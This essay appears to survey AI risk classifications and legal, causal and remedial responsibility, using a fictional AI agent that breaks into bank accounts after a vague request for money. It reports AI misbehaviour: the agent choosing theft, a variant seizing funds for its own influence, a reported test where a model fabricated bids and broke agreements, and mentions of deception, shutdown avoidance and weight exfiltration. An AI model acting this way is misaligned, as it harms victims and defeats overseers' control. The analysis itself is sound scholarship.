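# How classifying an AI risk as malfunction, misuse or independent agency affects who must fix it

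## Three descriptions of one failure, and three meanings of "responsible"

Classifications of AI risk sort the ways an AI system might cause harm, usually by what went wrong. Researchers, companies and governments use them to decide which dangers to study, test for and regulate. Three descriptions recur: malfunction, in which the system or its setup failed to work as designed; misuse, in which a person deliberately used the system to do harm; and independent agency, in which the system pursued a goal, or chose a means, that no person had chosen.

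Calling a failure a malfunction suggests that a manufacturer ought to repair it, and calling it misuse suggests that someone is to blame. Saying that the system acted on its own implicates nobody in particular, or perhaps everybody who let it run. These associations may not settle who must pay for the damage or who must stop it from happening again, because one event can fit all three descriptions with very little change to the facts, and the word "responsible" has several meanings that can apply to different parties.

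### A request for money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a fictional case in experiments on whom people hold responsible. Henry Brown has ordinary access to a powerful AI system that millions of people use. He asks it to "generate money quickly" without mentioning banks or crime. The system analyzes various options, chooses hacking, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

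Brown's system is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running code or using accounts, with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot could have given Brown criminal advice, but he would have had to commit the crime himself. Carro and Lagnado adopt a definition that includes "limited external control", and the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions "little to no human oversight". Having no person check each step is part of what makes a system an agent, and part of why people buy one, so it is not automatically a defect.

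The case is easy to imagine. In October 2026, *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cited sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. The article reports unauthorized access, not theft. A milder version of Brown's request has also occurred in simulation. The testing company Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 run a vending machine business for a simulated year against rival agents. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model finished with a record average balance of $11,182, and along the way it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

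Brown's request and the empty accounts involve several parties. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user gives it instructions. One company may be both developer and deployer, as seems likely in Brown's case, but often a second firm buys access to a model and decides which tools it may use. An attacker is anyone who wants the harm, whether the user or an outsider who hijacks the agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The victims are Zonda and its clients, though Zonda also runs the defenses that the agent got past. A regulator sets duties in advance and may investigate afterwards.

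### The same break-in, told three ways

An engineer who calls the break-in a malfunction starts with what the company failed to do. Perhaps training never taught the model to refuse such a plan, or no filter caught it, or the deployer gave the agent tools it did not need. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and presumably neither Brown nor the company intended a robbery. In one variant of the story, Carro and Lagnado have the developer skip security evaluations that could have anticipated the failure, which is the kind of fact this engineer would look for. But the engineer's account leaves out the agent's competence. In a narrow sense the system worked extremely well, because unlike a car with broken brakes, it studied several options and picked the most profitable one.

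In another version of the case, the only difference is that Brown tells the agent to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank". The agent finds flaws in the bank's systems, bypasses its protections and moves the funds out. Most people would call this misuse, and a prosecutor would begin with Brown's words and intention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse in much this way, adding that the user acts against the developer's intent. But the agent still did all the skilled work, and it did not refuse. Carro and Lagnado also describe a variant in which the developer's own testing had shown that the system could attack banking infrastructure, and the company released it anyway to outpace competitors. Classifying the event as misuse makes it easy to overlook that decision, which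 still matters even though Brown is guilty.

Put the vague instruction back, and an observer might prefer the agency framing. On this telling the important fact is that the agent selected the crime. Carro and Lagnado have a stronger version too, in which the agent selects the goal as well. Brown merely mentions that he has promising political projects and hopes to fund a campaign. The agent infers that money would increase its own influence, breaks into the bank, and sends the proceeds to accounts that it has created and controls. Here Brown asked for nothing at all. The people who fade from view are those upstream: somebody trained this model, gave it tools and let it act without approval. ("Selected" and "inferred" describe what the system did with the options before it. They carry no claim about consciousness.)

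The technical term closest to the agency framing is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or user intended. The developer and user may intend different things. In the misuse version, the agent does exactly what Brown wants, so it is aligned with its user but misaligned with a developer who wanted it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues also allow for this in their glossary, where the relevant intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society.

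Writers also disagree about whether misalignment is a kind of malfunction or an alternative to it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research organization Apollo Research, count it as one kind and call the rest "pure malfunctions". Shah and colleagues instead separate misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knew. The agent made a mistake if it drained the accounts because it had confused them with Brown's own, but it was misaligned if it knew that its developer did not intend the theft and went ahead. They use "know" very broadly, to cover even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training. An investigator would find it hard to tell which category applies, because that depends on a fact inside the model, and the bank's logs would look much the same either way.

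### Had anyone lost control?

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. It is better kept separate from the agency framing, which concerns where the harmful plan came from rather than whether anyone can still intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scenarios ranging from accidental to intentional, including cases in which people deliberately release highly agentic systems. A malfunction, a misuse or a misaligned choice could each end in loss of control, but in any of these cases Brown could also stop the system if the stop button works.

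The story does not settle this without one more fact, for instance that Zonda's staff saw the transfers and could not halt them before the money was gone. Even then, the answer depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude a robbery that ended the same afternoon. A US Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues has a much looser definition, covering a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would probably include Brown's agent.

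Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control in the literature, so they propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A theft of a few million dollars from one bank looks like deviation. If the same agent got loose in a country's payment system, that might be bounded loss of control, even though the cause was the same.

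*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to a particular party and level. By this definition, Brown is in control in the bank case from when he orders the break-in until the money arrives. Zonda is not, because its goal was to keep its clients' deposits safe. A headline saying "humans lost control" would therefore be true of Zonda but not of Brown.

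### Cause, liability and repair

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about the past, about money or punishment, or about what somebody must do next.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to bringing the harm about. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) deliberately uses a broad standard, under which a party needs only to be *a* cause, not the main one. It suggests counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Brown's request, the agent's choice of method, the decision to release the model and the hole in Zonda's defenses all meet this test. An AI system can be causally responsible in this sense, as can a storm, so a finding of causal responsibility rarely rules out many candidates.

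Legal liability means being bound by law to pay compensation or face a penalty. Porter and colleagues list four conditions for negligence, the most common route to liability in countries with an English-style legal system: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. The agent itself cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the same point about US law and AI-run digital wallets. Any liability for what the agent did therefore falls on a person or an institution, and it is often unclear which one. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protections for people who let an agent make purchases for them "murky".

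Private parties are also trying to assign responsibility themselves. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that large US banks were telling customers they could be financially responsible for their AI agents' errors. Such a warning might bind a customer who sends an agent into her own account. It seems less likely to bind Zonda's clients, who never hired Brown's agent, because contracts generally bind only the parties to them.

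Remedial responsibility is the duty to put the problem right or prevent its return, whoever caused it. The term comes from the political philosopher David Miller, who was writing about what nations owe to other nations in need. As Thom Brooks summarizes the theory, a nation may have to help even if it is not causally or morally responsible for the deprivation. Daniel Dzah's thesis on the theory lists Miller's six grounds for deciding who must act: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity, community, outcome responsibility and benefit. Applying a theory about poor nations to a robbed bank is a stretch, but the grounds of capacity and benefit apply easily. Only some parties can retrain a model or patch a bank's software, and a company that earns money from an agent has benefited from it whether or not the company did anything wrong.

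Porter and colleagues have no separate category for remedial responsibility. The closest they have is role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that attach to a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, phrases this as the question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something about the problem. Remedial responsibility is wider because it can arise even when nobody was assigned the job beforehand.

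The three meanings of "responsible" can apply to three different parties. Suppose Brown made his request at work, on his employer's behalf, and then left the agent running unsupervised. Brown is a cause of the theft. If a court found him negligent, his employer might have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for wrongs their staff commit in the course of the job. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that vicarious responsibility needs no causal contribution, so the employer could owe millions without having helped cause the theft. Only the developer can change how the model behaves the next time someone asks it for quick money. The developer is also a cause under Porter and colleagues' generous test, but its duty to retrain the model would not depend on that, and paying the bank's losses would not end that duty.

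### What the category could change

There is good reason to suspect that the category only records a judgement somebody has already made about who has to act, and doesn't change who that is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks "by causal responsibility to understand intervention points", according to who or what bears primary responsibility. In a scheme like that, one must decide that Brown is responsible before calling his case misuse, so the label cannot help anyone discover that he is. Shah and colleagues instead group risks by which safeguards would help, so their labels indicate what work to do. A label may still have consequences of its own later, when a budget, a statute or an investigating team is organized around it.

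The bank example suggests how to tell the difference. Moving from the vague request to the criminal one changes the label, but it also changes what Brown asked for. If Brown then goes to prison, his intention may explain it, and the word "misuse" may have added nothing. Malfunction and agency make a cleaner comparison because both can describe the original story without changing any details. If the payer, the investigator or the safeguard differs between those two, the description itself is part of the reason.

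The evidence on this varies in kind and value. Published taxonomies show which risks they group together and on what grounds. Conceptual arguments concern whether the categories misplace blame. One worry is that learning systems leave a "responsibility gap" in which no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible, and another is that some harm is structural and has no single party at fault. Legal texts are the most direct evidence on payment and punishment, because courts must apply their wording. Experiments and surveys can vary one detail at a time, although Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments vary the facts of the story more than its label. Company and research documents show which safeguards developers build and which problems they study under each heading. Case reports from 2025 and 2026 are messier than the other sources, but they record who actually investigated, paid or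 changed a product. Some of them involve a person who started an attack and an agent that carried out most of it.

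## How published risk taxonomies classify loss of control

Published taxonomies disagree on where loss of control belongs. One classifies it as a kind of malfunction, another as a form of misalignment, and others as a category of its own, while some have no heading for it. Much of the disagreement comes from the criterion each taxonomy uses to distinguish risks. Taxonomies may sort risks by what went wrong, which safeguard would help, what sort of damage could follow, or whose actions led to it. Only the last criterion explicitly requires identifying a responsible party, though the others tend to imply one.

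*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, gathered 65 documents that classify AI risks. Only eight define "risk", and 25 do not describe their methods in any detail. The repository divides AI risks into 24 subjects, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals. The average document mentions eight of these, and none mentions all 24. A scheme may therefore omit loss of control simply because its authors were interested in other risks.

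### Malfunction, misalignment or a category of its own

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official reference. The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, UK, commissioned the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control among the malfunctions. Calling it a malfunction suggests that whoever built or configured the system should look for the fault, but doesn't specify which of them should. The classification doesn't commit any government either, because the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

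This arrangement has the same weakness as the engineer's account of the robbery, which left out the agent's competence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the problem by describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One dimension, competency, distinguishes a model that fails at something people want from one that succeeds at something they do not want, as Brown's agent did. The paper also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two different risks, and allows the source of a risk to be a human, an AI or both.

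Shah and colleagues group risks by shared safeguards, using abstract features such as which actor has bad intent, rather than concrete domains such as "loss of human control". Their four areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They place "unintended, active loss of control" under misalignment, together with deception and scheming. Loss of control could also be passive, if people gradually handed over decisions to many systems and no system was working against them. That would probably be a structural risk, which Shah and colleagues define as harm from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

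The DeepMind paper also gives each area a "key driver". In misuse the user is an adversary, and in misalignment the AI is an adversary. Mistakes happen because the real world is complex, and structural risks come from incentives and culture. The paper is a developer's plan for its own research, so the company takes on the work of addressing misalignment as well as misuse, even though it calls the AI the adversary in misalignment. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope partly because they are much harder for a developer to address, often requiring new norms or institutions.

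Shah and colleagues say their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues therefore rule out using the four areas to pick out a single responsible party.

Two other documents treat loss of control as its own category. According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These are kinds of danger, and they can overlap, since an agent that nobody can stop may well be breaking into computers. The considerations that Chin reports for selecting systemic risks include speed, the size of the impact and whether the damage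 is difficult to reverse, but not fault. The code is written for companies that provide general-purpose models, so the provider remains responsible for the assessment if an event is moved from cyber offense to loss of control, although what it has to assess changes.

The other document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). This contradicts Bengio and colleagues' arrangement. If accidents and loss of control are separate types, a system that escapes human direction is not a broken product.

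*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for India, comes closest to making the duty to fix a risk part of the category's definition. It defines AI safety risks as hazards that emerge from design flaws and make a system deviate from its intended function. For readers without technical training, it offers a simple test, which a risk passes if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. A power cut that takes a system offline would presumably fail the test, because retraining the model would not help. Job losses also fail because, according to the paper, technical iteration alone cannot solve them.

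More surprisingly, Aggarwal and colleagues count a user's malicious deepfakes as a design flaw, because they trace the root cause to the absence of robust guardrails. They exclude the calculated use of autonomous weapons in war, because the weapon is performing exactly as designed. Loss of control would pass their test whenever a tighter design or better training could prevent it, and the fix would then fall to whoever can release the new version. But as in Grey and Segerie's scheme, one has to ask what could fix the risk before classifying it. The word "conceivably" also makes the test very broad. A better filter could conceivably have stopped almost any crime committed with an AI system, so classifying all these crimes as design flaws tells us little about the criminal's role.

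### Older schemes that asked whose actions mattered

In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy published a taxonomy of the ways an AI system might become dangerous, which Slattery and colleagues describe in some detail. It classifies systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by the cause, which could be people acting on purpose, people making a mistake, the environment, or the system itself acting "independently". Deliberate action, mistakes and independent action are close to misuse, malfunction and independent agency, although the mistakes in his taxonomy are made by people, while a malfunction seems to be a fault in the machine.

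*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies AI risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Most technical papers on extinction risk from AI had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and Critch and Russell wanted to include harms from many interacting systems or from deliberate misuse. They used fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from the disaster to be avoided and branches on a series of conditions until every possible case is covered.

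The tree ends in six types:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single institution is primarily responsible for creating or deploying the technology. The example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market.
- **Bigger than expected:** a technology affects far more people than its creators planned for, as when hateful text that a company generated for testing leaks onto the internet.
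- **Worse than expected:** a technology meant to have a large, good effect has a bad one. In one story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious.
- **Willful indifference:** the creators learn of the harm, or could, and carry on because the business is profitable.
- **Criminal weaponization:** people who want to do harm get hold of the technology or modify it.
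- **State weaponization:** governments use it in war or to oppress people.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy has no type for an AI system that acts on its own. Every type except diffusion of responsibility refers to the intentions of the technology's creators and whether the technology serves them, so they trace the behavior of even a very independent machine to a human institution. They place loss of control under two types. Diffusion of responsibility includes their story about a "production web", in which automated companies trade with one another until people depend on them and cannot shut them down. Impacts that are worse than expected include cases where a single system deceives its user or has an incentive to prevent the user from turning it off. The classification depends on how many institutions could answer for the outcome, not on how much control people have lost.

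Critch and Russell point out that a tree can be exhaustive and still useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own tree is sometimes hard to apply. In a footnote, they suggest that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful messages, might be an example of worse-than-expected impact "or perhaps" criminal weaponization. The choice between these labels determines whether the blame falls on a well-meaning company or on hostile users. Other people will probably have trouble classifying cases too, since Critch and Russell were unsure about one this well known.

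*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2023, has four categories, which Chin lists as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The names suggest four different parties: someone with bad intentions, competing developers, a careless organization and the AI itself. Loss of control fits most naturally under rogue AIs, so this scheme is the clearest early example of treating AI as an independent agent. After comparing these and many other schemes, Chin concluded that how catastrophic risks are categorized seems "fairly subjective".

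Slattery and colleagues turned Yampolskiy's scheme into what is now the most widely used set of tags for coding the causes of AI risks. They applied it to a sample of risks, changed whatever did not fit, and repeated this three times. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the current definitions. "Entity" records whether the risk is due to a decision or action by a human or by an AI system. "Intent" records whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "timing" records whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each tag also has an "other" option for unclear cases.

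The closest entries to loss of control are in a separate list of subjects, not among these causal tags. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is listed under system failures, and "Loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction. The entity tag identifies a party only as a cause of the risk, and only very roughly. Slattery and colleagues give poor choices of training data and improper use of a system as examples of human causes, so a negligent developer and a criminal user receive the same tag.

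### The bank robbery under each scheme

None of these documents discusses Henry Brown, so the placements in this table follow from their definitions. Several of the schemes also cover only much larger harms. Shah and colleagues include only incidents that significantly harm humanity, and Critch and Russell include only harm on the scale of a whole society. So suppose the agent did to a country's banking system what it did to Zonda.

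| Scheme | Brown asks it to "generate money quickly" | Brown orders the break-in | Party that the vague request points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use | Whoever built or configured the system |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment if the agent "knew" its developer did not intend the theft, otherwise a mistake | Misuse, and arguably misalignment too | The AI, or nobody in particular |
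| EU code of practice | Cyber offense, perhaps also loss of control | Cyber offense | The model's provider |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Accident or loss of control | Misuse | None named |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Safety risk from a design flaw | Safety risk from a design flaw | Whoever can release a new version |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | Criminal weaponization | The creator |
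| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | Malicious use | The AI |
| MIT causal tags | AI, intent unclear, post-deployment | Human, intentional, post-deployment | The AI |

When Brown orders the break-in, most of the schemes classify it as misuse or something very similar and attribute it to him. The exceptions are the EU code, which assigns the same type of danger regardless of whose idea the break-in was, and *ASTRA*, which treats a missing guardrail as a design flaw whether or not the user is a criminal.

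The schemes differ much more on the vague request. A reader who starts from the *International AI Safety Report* would look for a fault in the product, while one who starts from Hendrycks and colleagues would see a rogue machine. The facts are identical, so the wording changes which party comes to mind. It doesn't change anyone's duty, because neither document imposes one. The EU code is the scheme in the table most closely tied to regulation, and it points to the same party in both versions of the story.

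Only some schemes also take account of facts about the developer. Critch and Russell would presumably classify the knowing release in Carro and Lagnado's variant as willful indifference, and Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for the AI race. Bengio and colleagues would still classify the vague request as a malfunction, and Aggarwal and colleagues would still classify it as a design flaw. Neither label shows whether the developer was unlucky or reckless, which an investigator would want to know before assigning blame, though perhaps not before ordering a repair.

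The MIT tag for intent is also hard to apply to the theft. When Brown's request was vague, the theft was an unexpected outcome of the request. But it was an expected outcome of the agent's plan, because the agent chose to get the money by hacking. The definition of intent refers to "pursuing a goal", and both Brown and the agent were pursuing one. Slattery and colleagues explain elsewhere that they mean the goal of an entity, which suggests that a coder who has tagged the AI as the cause should look at the AI's goal. Many coders would probably still think of Brown's intention first and so call the theft unintentional.

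### What coders do with the causal tags

The MIT project has tagged risks that people have written about, and a related project has applied the same tags to actual incidents. The results are quite different.

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,612 risks from their 65 documents. They attributed 41% to AI systems, 39% to humans and 20% to something else or to no clear cause. They classified 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The repository has grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. MIT Sloan reported that its first version, from 2024, attributed 51% of risks to AI and 34% to humans. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, displays the same tags for 988 incidents.

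| Collection | AI | Human | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, first version | 51% | 34% | 35% | 37% |
| Repository, 1,612 risks | 41% | 39% | 34% | 35% |
| AI Incident Database, 988 incidents | 71% | 28% | 42% | 57% |

The fall from 51% to 41% presumably occurred because the 22 documents added to the project described risks differently. It does not mean that AI systems became less dangerous. Slattery and colleagues told their coders to record each risk as its authors presented it, without inferring intent, so the percentages measure how people write about AI. A document that lists many small risks also counts for more than one that lists a few large ones.

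Combining the tags gives a rough idea of how often each framing appears in this literature. Risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment, which is roughly misuse, make up 18% of the total. Risks that AI causes unintentionally after deployment, which is closest to malfunction, make up 15%. Risks that AI causes intentionally after deployment make up only 5%, so by this measure the agency framing is much less common than the other two. Even so, almost half of the documents mention AI systems pursuing their own goals.

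Intentional AI harm may look more common among the incidents because of how they were tagged. The database has 416 intentional incidents and attributes only 281 incidents to humans. Even if all 281 were intentional, as well as the eight whose entity is "other", at least 127 intentional incidents must carry the AI tag. AI systems are very unlikely to have chosen their own harmful goals in more than a tenth of all reported incidents. More likely, the classifier often recorded the AI as the cause and a person's purpose as the intent, for example when somebody used a video generator for fraud. The definition's examples of intentional risk include an AI that people deliberately programmed to deceive, which would encourage this combination.

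The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers a larger set of reports from the same database, classifies 51% of incidents as intentional. A timeline from the same initiative shows that the share of incidents classified as intentional and the share attributed to humans both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, systems that generate video, voices or images came to account for around half of all reported incidents. The growth in human-caused harm may therefore be mostly a growth in deepfakes, and it provides little evidence about agents like Brown's.

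Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also worked from the AI Incident Database but didn't use the MIT tags. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* identifies six ways harm occurs and divides them into intentional and unintentional. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems, while the unintentional ones include AI failures. An analyst using only those two categories would probably have to put Brown's vague request among the failures, because no person intended a theft.

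### How often coders agree

Percentages like these depend on how accurately the risks were coded. In the MIT repository, one reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where that seemed relevant, so there is no second set of codes to check the first against. The team was more careful in choosing which documents to include. At the start, two people separately screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21.

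*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to measure agreement on a large set of real incidents. The researchers began with about 683 million news records, mostly in English and Chinese, and used keywords and a language model to find reports of AI risks. They kept the roughly 265,000 reports that described a concrete event with an identifiable actor, an AI system and at least a time or a place. A second model then judged which reports described the same event, and the researchers grouped reports only if every pair in the group matched. This produced 54,386 incidents, whereas a looser rule had put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

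Zhang and colleagues assigned causal tags to 2,285 of these incidents, giving each an entity (AI or human), an intent and a timing, which makes eight possible combinations. A language model proposed the labels, then two experts independently annotated each incident and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the two experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If p is the share of cases on which they agree and e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

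kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If there are two labels and each expert uses them equally often, the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.74 means that the experts agree on 87% of cases. Researchers usually call this "substantial" agreement, and it is respectable for a difficult judgement about cause.

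The 0.74 figure may overstate how well the experts agreed on intent. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for the whole annotation, which also covers the subject of the risk and its level under the EU's AI Act, so agreement on intent could be well below 0.74 without readers being able to tell. The experts were also reviewing labels that a model had already suggested. If both tended to accept plausible suggestions, they would agree more often than if they had chosen the labels themselves.

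The labels for the full collection are less reliable, because a model assigned them. It matched the experts' entity tag on 80% of test incidents and their intent tag on 78%. If it does equally well on the rest, roughly 10,700 of the 54,386 incidents have the wrong entity tag. If its errors on the two tags are independent, it gets both right in only about 63% of cases. Its F1 scores, which penalize missing the rarer labels more heavily, were much lower, at 0.53 for entity and 0.54 for intent. The tags are probably weakest for unusual incidents, which may include the ones where an AI system did something nobody asked for.

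A smaller study, reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), compared people with models directly. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal tags, all eight matched the consensus clearly more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. By that measure, the causal taxonomy was the least difficult one for the models, as the update says, but the result also means that the reviewers must have disagreed on some of the tags before their discussion. With ten incidents and three causal tags for each, the study is too small to show how often experts in general would disagree.

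### If a duty depended on the tag

Suppose a law required the developer to repair the system whenever the cause was "AI", and required the user to pay whenever the cause was "human". If assessors disagreed on 13% of cases, the party responsible in those cases would depend on who did the assessing. Developers and users would each have good reason to argue for the tag that made the other responsible. If nobody had measured agreement on a particular tag, legislators could not estimate how often assessors would disagree about it.

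Courts regularly decide contested questions of cause and intention, and they have much more evidence than a coder with five news summaries. An investigator could read Brown's instructions, examine the agent's logs and question the developer's staff. That would resolve many of the disagreements caused by incomplete reports, but not those about whose goal the word "intent" refers to, because coders may know exactly what happened and still choose different tags.

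Zhang and colleagues seem to have anticipated this kind of use. They say their labels are not definitive legal judgments and suit aggregate analysis and benchmarking better than "formal adjudication of individual incidents". A rule that needed a firm answer could avoid the labels altogether. It could give the same party a duty under every heading, as the EU code does with providers, or it could depend on who can change the system, as the *ASTRA* test implicitly does. People could still dispute who that is, especially when one company trains the model and another decides what tools it gets, but an investigator can at least answer the question without deciding what the agent intended.

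## Arguments over whether these categories misplace blame

Two people classifying AI failures could agree on every label and still both focus on the wrong party. Several writers think the common terms for these failures encourage this mistake. Some argue that "accident" and "misuse" hide the people who created the danger. Others argue that learning systems leave nobody to blame, or that the blame falls on whoever happened to be operating the machine. These concerns differ, so a reader has to consider which one fits a given case.

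### The incentives behind the last actor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticized what was then the usual way of dividing the subject, into accidents and misuse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Misuse" draws attention to the person who misused the technology, and "accident" to the system that behaved in an unintended way. Each is only the last step in a chain of causes.
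2. Policymakers then concentrate on that last step, for instance by writing ethical guidelines for engineers or punishing the culprit.
3. In many situations, a change in one agent's behavior would leave the risk about as high as before.
4. So policies that rely on these two categories alone will often miss the causes that matter most.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares structural risk to an avalanche. Somebody sets it off, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep. The slope stands for the incentives behind a structural risk, which can exist even when an AI system works perfectly and nobody abuses it. For example, if AI helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

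Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had turned the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would regulation and liability rules that stopped every company from taking the same shortcut, and only legislatures, agencies and courts can make such rules.

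Competition could also have contributed to the bank robbery. Suppose the developer released Brown's agent early because a rival was about to release one. Even if a court sent Brown to prison and the developer retrained its model, the next company would still be under the same pressure to release early.

The Uber case is a slightly awkward example, though, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if one small group of engineers had left the braking system on. The argument works better for the accident rate of a whole industry than for a single crash.

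*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, keeps most of the argument but treats structure as a perspective on any risk, not as a separate kind of risk. On this view, the Uber crash involved both some incompetence and some bad incentives, and a person who calls it an accident can still ask why the brake was off. It also makes no sense, on this view, to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The DeepMind paper uses "structural" more narrowly and gives structural risks their own heading.

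Zwetsloot and Dafoe also noticed that the two categories affected whom people consulted. Those who worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology for lessons, while those who worried about accidents turned to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, who study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them. But their diagnosis can leave no one responsible for fixing the problem. They acknowledge that no overarching authority can impose safety rules on all countries.

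### Does "accident" excuse the developer?

The AI researcher David Krueger made a sharper accusation in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad.) He thinks that most of this risk is structural, as with climate change, but he does not think that this makes anyone innocent:

1. Companies will deploy AI in ways that they know, or ought to know, could be disastrous, because they expect to gain from it.
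2. Accepting such a danger for one's own benefit is negligent or reckless, however good one's intentions are.
3. People understand "accident" to mean something that nobody could have predicted, and "misuse" to mean that somebody wanted the harm.
4. So "accident" excuses the companies and "misuse" accuses them of something they did not do. A debate that has only these two words has no name for what they did.

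Krueger later added that he objects mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

The premise about what people understand by "accident" drew the most disagreement. Rohin Shah, lead author of the later DeepMind paper, replied in the comments that when a company releases a product, "accident" seems closer to ascribing blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if no specific person or organization had done wrong. He agreed with Krueger that "accident" does suggest blamelessness when no product is involved.

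Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that blaming the developer would make people think developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. They were partly judging the words by different standards. Shah was considering which word assigns blame, while Krueger was also considering which word leads people to the right fix. A word could easily do only one of these. For example, "Boeing's accident" identifies a culprit but doesn't explain why a competent manufacturer would take such a risk.

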